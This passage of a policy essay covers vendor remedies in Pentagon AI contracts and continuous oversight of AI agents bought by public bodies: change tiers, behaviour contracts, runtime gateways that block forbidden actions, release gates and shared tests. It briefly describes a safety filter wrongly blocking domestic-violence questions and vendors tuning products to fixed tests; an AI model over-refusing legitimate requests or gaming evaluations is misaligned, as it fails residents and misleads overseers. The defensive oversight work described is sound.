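A better contract would settle the question before anyone was blocked. It could name officials on both sides to review a block, give them an hour to decide, and specify whose decision is final if they disagree. The Pentagon would probably insist on having the final word, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether its classifiers still enforced a limit or only gave a warning. A vendor negotiating these terms now should check the 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11, in case it affects what the Pentagon can accept.

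### What a vendor can do about a breach

Suppose a vendor's contract bans mass surveillance of Americans, and the vendor learns that an agency has used its model for that. The vendor has few useful remedies, and which ones it has depends on how the government bought the model.

Under an ordinary federal contract, a contractor that disagrees with the government normally has to keep performing while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The remedy is usually money, often awarded months or years later. That suits a builder whom the government has underpaid. But an AI vendor that objects to its system being used for surveillance may have been paid on time, so it would struggle to prove a financial loss, and the surveillance would have continued throughout the dispute.

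Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly other transaction agreements, as Anthropic's 2025 agreement was. These agreements fall outside the main federal procurement rules and the Contract Disputes Act, so the vendor has only the dispute process it negotiated. A vendor with a strong bargaining position could benefit from this, since it could ask for a quick decision by an independent reviewer. But a vendor that negotiates a deal in a few days may not get a useful process.

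The third route is through an integrator. The Pentagon also used Claude on classified networks through a system supplied by the defence company Palantir. When an integrator supplies the system, the developer's usage limits may appear only in its commercial contract with the integrator. If the government ignores them, the developer has to complain to the integrator, which may be reluctant to confront its most important customer.

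The vendor could try to terminate the contract, but termination comes after the breach and withdraws the model from every use, including those the vendor supports. Termination may not even be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

A vendor also has some informal power, because the customer will want the next version. The vendor could delay that version or train it to refuse the disputed task. This has been risky since September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because of the company's influence over future versions. A vendor that used such influence to enforce its limits would strengthen the department's case for excluding it.

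A vendor can win a constitutional lawsuit against the government without getting its limits on use into a contract. In Anthropic's California case, Lin stopped the government from punishing the company for its speech, but her March injunction didn't require the department to keep using Claude, and she noted that it was free to choose another vendor.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. But the court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the term, so on the majority's reasoning a vendor that refuses privately would run much the same risk.

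### Contracts and public law

Tillipman uses the dispute to argue that contracts can't substitute for public law. She calls the current approach "regulation by contract". Sanchez-Graells uses the same term when he criticises the EU model clauses, but he worries that small buyers lack the skill to regulate vendors. Tillipman worries instead that no contract between the government and a company is a suitable way to regulate the government.

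A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can amend it privately whenever they agree, whereas Congress debates a statute in public and the statute applies to everyone until Congress changes it. OpenAI's limits on surveillance changed after a weekend of public anger, and Altman announced the new wording on social media. If the Pentagon buys from four developers, it could face four different surveillance limits and use the model with the weakest one. Tillipman also points out that the administration is removing many standard procurement rules, so more depends on the terms of each deal.

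The government starts from the principle, which Anthropic also accepts, that private companies shouldn't make military decisions. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. On this view, Congress and the Constitution already set the limits on surveillance and the use of force, and a supplier that adds its own is claiming a power nobody gave it. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the D.C. Circuit's April order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

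A military that expects to need a certain function shouldn't depend on a supplier that has refused to provide it, whatever the supplier's reasons. This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but a weaker one for the measures that went further, because Anthropic had offered to help with the transition and a ban on Claude at civilian agencies did nothing to protect military operations.

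It is harder to say whether the Pentagon could have removed Claude by ordinary means. Ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules also cover risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo. But the rule she cited as an example applies to companies that the government has suspended or debarred, or is trying to, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude. The department could instead have banned Claude in each new contract, which would have been slower but would not have required calling Anthropic a security risk.

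Tillipman and the government both think that a vendor's terms of service are a poor place to settle how the military may use AI. The government concludes that vendors should permit whatever is lawful. Tillipman replies that the government is then usually the first to decide what is lawful, and often the only one able to do so before it acts. She wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. Congress could, for example, define which uses of AI count as surveillance and require a warrant for them. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and a vendor could then accept "any lawful use" with less need to trust the department's interpretation.

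## How could contractual oversight be made continuous?

Even if Congress settled what the government may do with AI, each buyer would still need to know whether its own system continues to work as agreed. Many contracts require a careful check at acceptance, then very little until somebody complains. Four proposals would spread the checking over the life of the contract: sorting changes by risk, writing rules that software can check, testing every change before release, and sharing the tests among buyers. Researchers have tried the software rules and release tests on real models, but risk sorting and shared tests are supported mostly by argument.

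### Sorting changes by risk

Under tiered change control, the contract lists the kinds of change a system may undergo. For each kind, it fixes how much notice the buyer gets, which tests the new version has to pass and who approves it. FedRAMP already sorts security changes to cloud services in a similar way, and a predetermined change control plan does part of the same job for medical devices. A city that buys its benefits assistant from an integrator might agree on something like this:

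| Change | Notice | Tests before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server move or bug fix not meant to alter answers | Monthly log | Quick check for changed answers | Integrator |
| Edited prompt or replaced guidance document | Five working days | Affected topics, plus scenarios for every forbidden action | Integrator, or the city if a test fails |
| New model, new tool or changed safeguards | 30 days, or as much as the developer gives | Full test of the old and new versions | City's service manager |
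| New purpose, such as deciding claims | 90 days | New acceptance test and legal review | City's head of housing |
| Urgent security fix | Same day | Forbidden-action scenarios first, full test within five working days | Integrator, then the service manager |

Abbasi and colleagues offer a method for writing such terms. They looked for recurring themes in research on human-AI interaction, responsible AI, requirements engineering and public procurement, and grouped them into five dimensions: transparency, human oversight, users' competence, accountability and adaptivity. Adaptivity covers systems that change, and here they worry that staff won't know why the system has treated two similar cases differently. For each dimension, the buyer turns a principle into a requirement and the requirement into a clause. The clause can set a mandatory minimum, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition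 of acceptance. For adaptivity, the city could make notice of a new model mandatory and give extra marks to bidders that let it choose when to switch. The method doesn't specify notice periods or approvers, so the figures in the table are judgments that a city would have to adjust.

A vendor has a reason to put its changes in the lowest tier, and even an honest vendor can misjudge a change, as Anthropic did when it instructed its coding tool to give shorter answers. The tier should therefore depend on what the vendor altered, and a bad test result should move the change up a tier regardless of its label.

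A developer that serves one model to all its customers won't wait for a city's approval. The tiers can still bind the integrator, which usually chooses the model version and when to switch. If the product offers no choice of version, the city should ask instead for notice, permission to test and a right to end the contract without a charge. A buyer with little bargaining power can also realistically ask for these. A monthly change log takes an integrator almost no extra work, because it needs one to run its own product.

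Urgent security fixes need their own row because attackers may exploit a flaw within hours. But the integrator might label other changes urgent to avoid the requirements in the other rows. The contract can limit this by requiring the full test soon after each urgent fix, and a meeting with the city if the integrator uses the urgent route more than, say, three times a year.

### Rules that software can check

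A test is only as good as the description of what the system should do. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts design by contract, a method in which programmers state what a piece of software needs before it runs and what it must then deliver. Song argues that most changes in an agent's behaviour start outside the team that runs it, for instance when a provider retires a model or an official revises a policy. The team should therefore keep a stable written statement of the behaviour it wants, and treat the prompt and the model as replaceable parts.

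1. The owner of the service and an engineer write a behaviour contract for one important decision. It covers who may ask, what triggers the decision, what evidence the agent needs, which outcomes are acceptable, how to judge them, and the limits on time, cost and tools. Each rule gets a permanent number.
2. They turn each rule into scenarios, including ordinary cases, borderline cases, failures of a data source and hostile requests.
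3. They look at real records to find out whether the required evidence exists. If it doesn't, the owner narrows the rule or tells the agent when to decline.
4. Engineers enforce the limits on authority in software outside the model. The agent proposes an action, and a separate gateway allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
5. Each release has a manifest, a list of the exact model, prompt, tools and rules in it. A new model that the provider forces on the customer counts as a new release and goes through the tests again.
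6. After release, software compares every real run with the rules and scenarios. The team then works out whether to fix the software, the data, the scenarios or the rule itself.

For the city's assistant, a shortened behaviour contract might look like this:

```
contract: benefit-eligibility, version 1.2
trigger: a resident asks whether they qualify
required evidence: current rules, household record
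R1  must: name the rule behind every answer
R2  must not: treat a missing record as "not eligible"
R3  must not: submit or change a claim
R4  hand over to a caseworker when: record missing or out of date
pass mark: R2, R3, R4 in 5 runs out of 5; R1 in 95% of cases
```

Rule R2 follows one of Song's better points, that a failed search is different from a search that finds nothing. If the records system times out, the assistant has learned nothing about the resident. Song tested this distinction on a small program that allocates electrical power among data centres. Customers needed 600 kilowatts, one site could supply 400, and the other site's record was missing. Conventional code counted the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version that followed the contract reported that it lacked the evidence to answer.

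That program contained no language model, and the paper's other example, a tool that approves product reviews, uses invented numbers. Editing the tool's prompt raises its score from 182 to 191 out of 200 test cases, but the tool also approves three reviews containing personal data, so the release test blocks the change. (The paper prints the new score as 93.5%, although its rows add up to 95.5%.) The examples explain the method well but aren't evidence that it makes a real agent more reliable, and Song says a controlled study is still needed.

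For safety rules, Song runs each case three to five times and requires the agent to succeed every time, because even one forbidden action is a breach. Suppose the city has 40 scenarios for R2 to R4 and runs each five times. If the runs are independent, an assistant that broke a rule in 2% of runs would fail this test about 98% of the time, but one that broke a rule in 0.5% of runs would pass about 37% of the time. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out rare breaches, so the city also needs to check live use.

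The cost is manageable if the buyer starts small. Song suggests beginning with one contract for one decision, with 8 to 20 scenarios, and adding more contracts only after the first has caught a real problem.

Some things a city wants, such as kindness to residents in distress, won't fit into a numbered rule. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI and public space, shows how a simple score can hide disagreement. Montréal residents compared pictures of public spaces from an image model tuned to local preferences with those from the original model. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Dropping the neutral judgments would give the tuned model 70% support, although only a third of all judgments favoured it. Mushkani wants cities to document such disagreement and discuss it openly. For the benefits assistant,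 a panel of residents and caseworkers could read a sample of conversations twice a year, and the contract could require the integrator to answer the panel's findings in writing. This is a weaker control than a pass mark, but a pass mark for kindness would probably measure something other than kindness.

### Blocking forbidden actions during use

A release test can't stop an agent from going wrong in a situation that nobody wrote a scenario for. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks each action as the agent proposes it. ContrAgent turns a rule such as "no refund before approval" into a small program that tracks what the agent has done so far. Before a tool runs, the program can block the call, replace it with a safe one or pass it to a person, and it tells the agent which rule applied.

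They tried it on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model that judges each action | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

When Xiao and colleagues moved the agent to a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks it blocked fell from 94% to 45% with the rules in the prompt. With ContrAgent it stayed at 98%, because the rules sit outside the model. This is their most useful result for a buyer, since a city that had its most important limits enforced this way would have much less to fear from a forced change of model.

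The design could also help with disputes over blame. Each ContrAgent rule separates what the agent must do from what its surroundings must provide. If the assistant gives a resident a bad answer because the city's records system returned nothing, the log can show that the city's side failed. If the record arrived and the assistant ignored a required step, the supplier is at fault.

ContrAgent can check actions and simple patterns in text, but not meaning. It could stop the benefits assistant from submitting a claim without consent, but not from explaining the claim wrongly, which is the more likely failure for a mostly conversational system. People also have to choose the rules carefully. When Xiao and colleagues scored older recordings of Claude 3.7, they found no task that the model completed on all four attempts without breaking a rule. Most breaches were of one rule, which barred sending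 the customer a message and using a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model succeeded on between 19% and 59% of tasks, depending on the field. A contract that treated every rule as equally serious would have put a usable agent repeatedly in breach. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software, so independent tests would be useful.

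*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides rules by seriousness into hard and soft. A single violation of a hard rule is a breach, but the agent may break a soft rule if it corrects itself within a set number of steps. In 1,980 sessions with seven models, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and agents recovered from soft violations between 17% and 100% of the time. The checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action. Compliance of 88% is too low for actions such as paying out money, so a buyer should ask for the figure for the model it will use.

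In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent's owner cryptographically signs each version of the rules and the system issues signed receipts, which would make it hard for either side to alter the rules after a dispute begins. *Agent Contracts* (2026) limits how much computing, time and delegated work an agent may use. According to that paper, halting a model mid-task would need support from the model's provider, so an integrator can't promise this by itself.

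### Tests that every change must pass

A release gate is a test that a new version must pass before it goes into service. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound if it keeps the chance of accepting a non-compliant system below an agreed level. He also defines behaviour as the combined product of the code, data, model, prompt and computing environment. A city that replaces only a guidance document should therefore test the whole assistant with the new document in it.

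*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports on four weeks of using an automated release gate on a marketing assistant still in development. The gate ran 38 times on more than 20 releases and measured completed tasks, memory of earlier turns, speed, safety, and whether answers cited their sources. A release went ahead if it met all five thresholds. The gate rejected it outright if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, and otherwise held it for a person to decide. Two releases failed badly, both on citing sources, and the gate would have passed them without that measure. Because the evidence comes from one developer's own product, with thresholds based on the product's earlier scores, it supports using several measures more strongly than it supports any of the specific numbers.

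Buyers can also gate model updates by running their own tests before deployment. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) grouped 25 programming prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable, but tasks that needed strictly formatted data often broke when the model changed. One function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but with so few runs it could easily have been chance. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that nobody has a good way to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough.

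Separate scores for each topic are worth the trouble, because the average a customer sees can rise while many answers get worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 public questions 50 times. They called a question reliably worse if the chance of a correct answer had clearly fallen by at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, although 6% of the questions got reliably worse. On instruction-following, the average rose by 1.9 points, while 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse.

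The minimum score for each topic needs to allow for chance. Suppose the city's 500 questions cover ten topics with 50 questions each, and a sound assistant gets 96% right. If the city requires at least 45 correct answers on every topic, that assistant will fail at least one topic by chance about 13% of the time. With a minimum of 44, this falls to about 3%.

A gate can also compare the new version with the old one question by question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains why this detects smaller declines. Suppose the old assistant gets 480 of the 500 questions right and the new one gets 470. If the city treats these as two separate samples and the two versions are equally good, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a decline. Now suppose that 14 answers went from right to wrong and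 four from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, each of these 18 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, and at least 14 would go the wrong way only about 1.5% of the time. This is much better evidence of a real decline. In tests on far larger sets of questions, Kübler and colleagues could confirm a fall in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points.

The new version in this example still gets more than the 465 correct answers that the city's contract requires. The contract should therefore state whether a real decline that stays above the minimum blocks a release. A sensible rule would block the release if the integrator chose to make the change, but not if the new version replaces a model that is about to be withdrawn.

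Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, which almost halved one of their test sets. This saves money for an engineer tuning a model but is riskier for a buyer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared five updates of open-weight models and found no general way to predict which answers would get worse. Reducing the cost of marking is safer for the buyer. If software marks the 500 answers each week, and a person spends two minutes checking each of about 40 (those marked wrong and a small sample of the rest), the checking takes roughly 70 hours a year.

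If a test never changes, the vendor has an incentive to tune its product to the questions. Song would keep some test cases hidden and use them for release decisions. Once an engineer had looked at a hidden case to fix a fault, it would move to the ordinary test set and a new case would replace it. Song would also bar any software that improves the agent from changing the criteria used to judge the agent. Maiorano kept adding questions from real use, and the test set grew from 59 questions to 133. A contract should also limit the number of attempts at the test, as a good plan for changing a medical device does.

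For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a shadow deployment, in which the model runs alongside the existing process and staff record its answers without acting on them. This tests the model on real questions that no test set contains. But the city must pay for a second system and send it residents' personal data, so it should reserve shadow deployments for new models and new purposes.

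### Sharing the tests

A small town may be unable to do much of this alone. If writing a good test question takes 15 minutes, a set of 500 takes 125 hours, or five hours each if 25 towns share the work. The towns could pay an independent laboratory to run the shared questions on each vendor's product every month, and each town's contract could state that the laboratory's results count as evidence of a breach.

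A pool of towns could also store the product's answers, which would give new members a record of how it behaved before they joined. Xu and Wu published all their models' answers in this way, so other researchers can score them again without paying to repeat the questions, even after OpenAI retires the models.

Shared testing also strengthens small buyers in negotiations. A vendor can ignore one town's complaint more easily than a published failure that 25 customers can act on. The GovAI Coalition, or the cooperative programme behind most of the state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari studied, could organise the testing.

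There is little direct evidence on how well such a pool would work. The shared questions can cover national benefit rules but not one town's prompt, documents or local schemes, so each town would still need perhaps 50 questions of its own, sent through its own account. Vendors would have more reason to tune their products to a test that decides 25 contracts, so the laboratory would have to replace questions regularly. It could publish the old ones so that vendors can check its marking.

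An auditor also has to be technically independent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no clear further difference. Although the experiment tested handing over work rather than marking it, it suggests that an auditor who marks answers with the same model that wrote them will tend to miss that model's mistakes, whoever pays the auditor. Payment also affects independence, so buyers should choose and pay the laboratory themselves.

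### A year with the benefits assistant

Suppose the city signs a one-year contract with an integrator. The contract requires the assistant to answer at least 465 of the 500 questions correctly, with at least 44 of the 50 correct on each topic, and to obey R2 to R4 in all 200 scenario runs. The product calls a dated snapshot of a developer's model.

| Date | Event | Who acts | Term that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
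| 11 January | The assistant gets 480 answers right and breaks no rule | City accepts it; both sides store the answers and the manifest | Acceptance test |
| 19 April | A prompt for shorter answers breaks R2 in four runs | City refuses the change; integrator releases a corrected version on 3 May | City approval when a test fails |
| 1 June | The developer announces that the snapshot will retire on 31 July | Integrator tells the city by 8 June | Duty to forward notices within five working days |
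| 14 June to 2 July | The successor gets 484 right | City tests and approves it | Evaluation window |
| 5 July | The successor goes into service | Integrator switches and keeps the old release ready | City's choice of switching date |
| 13 and 15 July | Scores fall to 458 and 455 | City sends a notice of failure | Minimum score, missed on two days in one week |
| 16 July | The old release returns and scores 479 | Integrator rolls back | Duty to restore a passing score within five working days |
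| 27 July | The successor returns with a second model beside it and scores 473 | City tests and approves the combination | Approval of a new model |
| 12 October | The city renews for one year | Head of housing | No automatic renewal |

The April prompt would have passed on accuracy alone, since the assistant still got 478 answers right. But when the records system timed out, the assistant's shorter answers sometimes left out the explanation and said only that the resident didn't qualify. The integrator first suggested adding a sentence to the prompt. The city's service manager asked instead for a check outside the model that would block any answer on eligibility until a record had arrived. The contract didn't let her dictate the repair, but it let her refuse a version that failed, so the integrator, which wanted the new version released, had a reason to agree.

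In July, a week after the city switched to the new model, the developer tightened the model's safety filter. The filter then blocked questions that mentioned domestic violence, which are common among residents who need urgent rehousing. Neither the city nor the integrator had any warning, but the city didn't have to prove who was at fault. The integrator could roll back to the old snapshot because the city had switched 26 days before the developer retired it. If the city had waited until 30 July to switch, it would have had no working version to return to.

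The rollback gained them 15 days. The integrator asked the developer to adjust the filter and got no answer in time, so it sent the blocked questions to a second company's model, which had to pass the same tests. If that had failed, the city would have passed rehousing questions to its caseworkers from 1 August, paid 70% of the fee, and gained the right to terminate after 20 working days.

Mushkani argues that cities should periodically recommission their AI systems instead of keeping them by default. By October, the head of housing had nine months of scores, the integrator's change log and a report from the residents' panel. The assistant was scoring slightly lower than in January but well above its minimum, and the integrator had forwarded its notices on time and fixed both failures. The panel found the answers accurate but curt towards people in distress. The city turned down the integrator's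 discounted three-year offer and renewed for one year, because the developer could still change its filters without warning. It made the second model a permanent requirement and asked for a written plan on tone by March. It also kept its reserve questions secret so that rival bidders could take the same test the following autumn.
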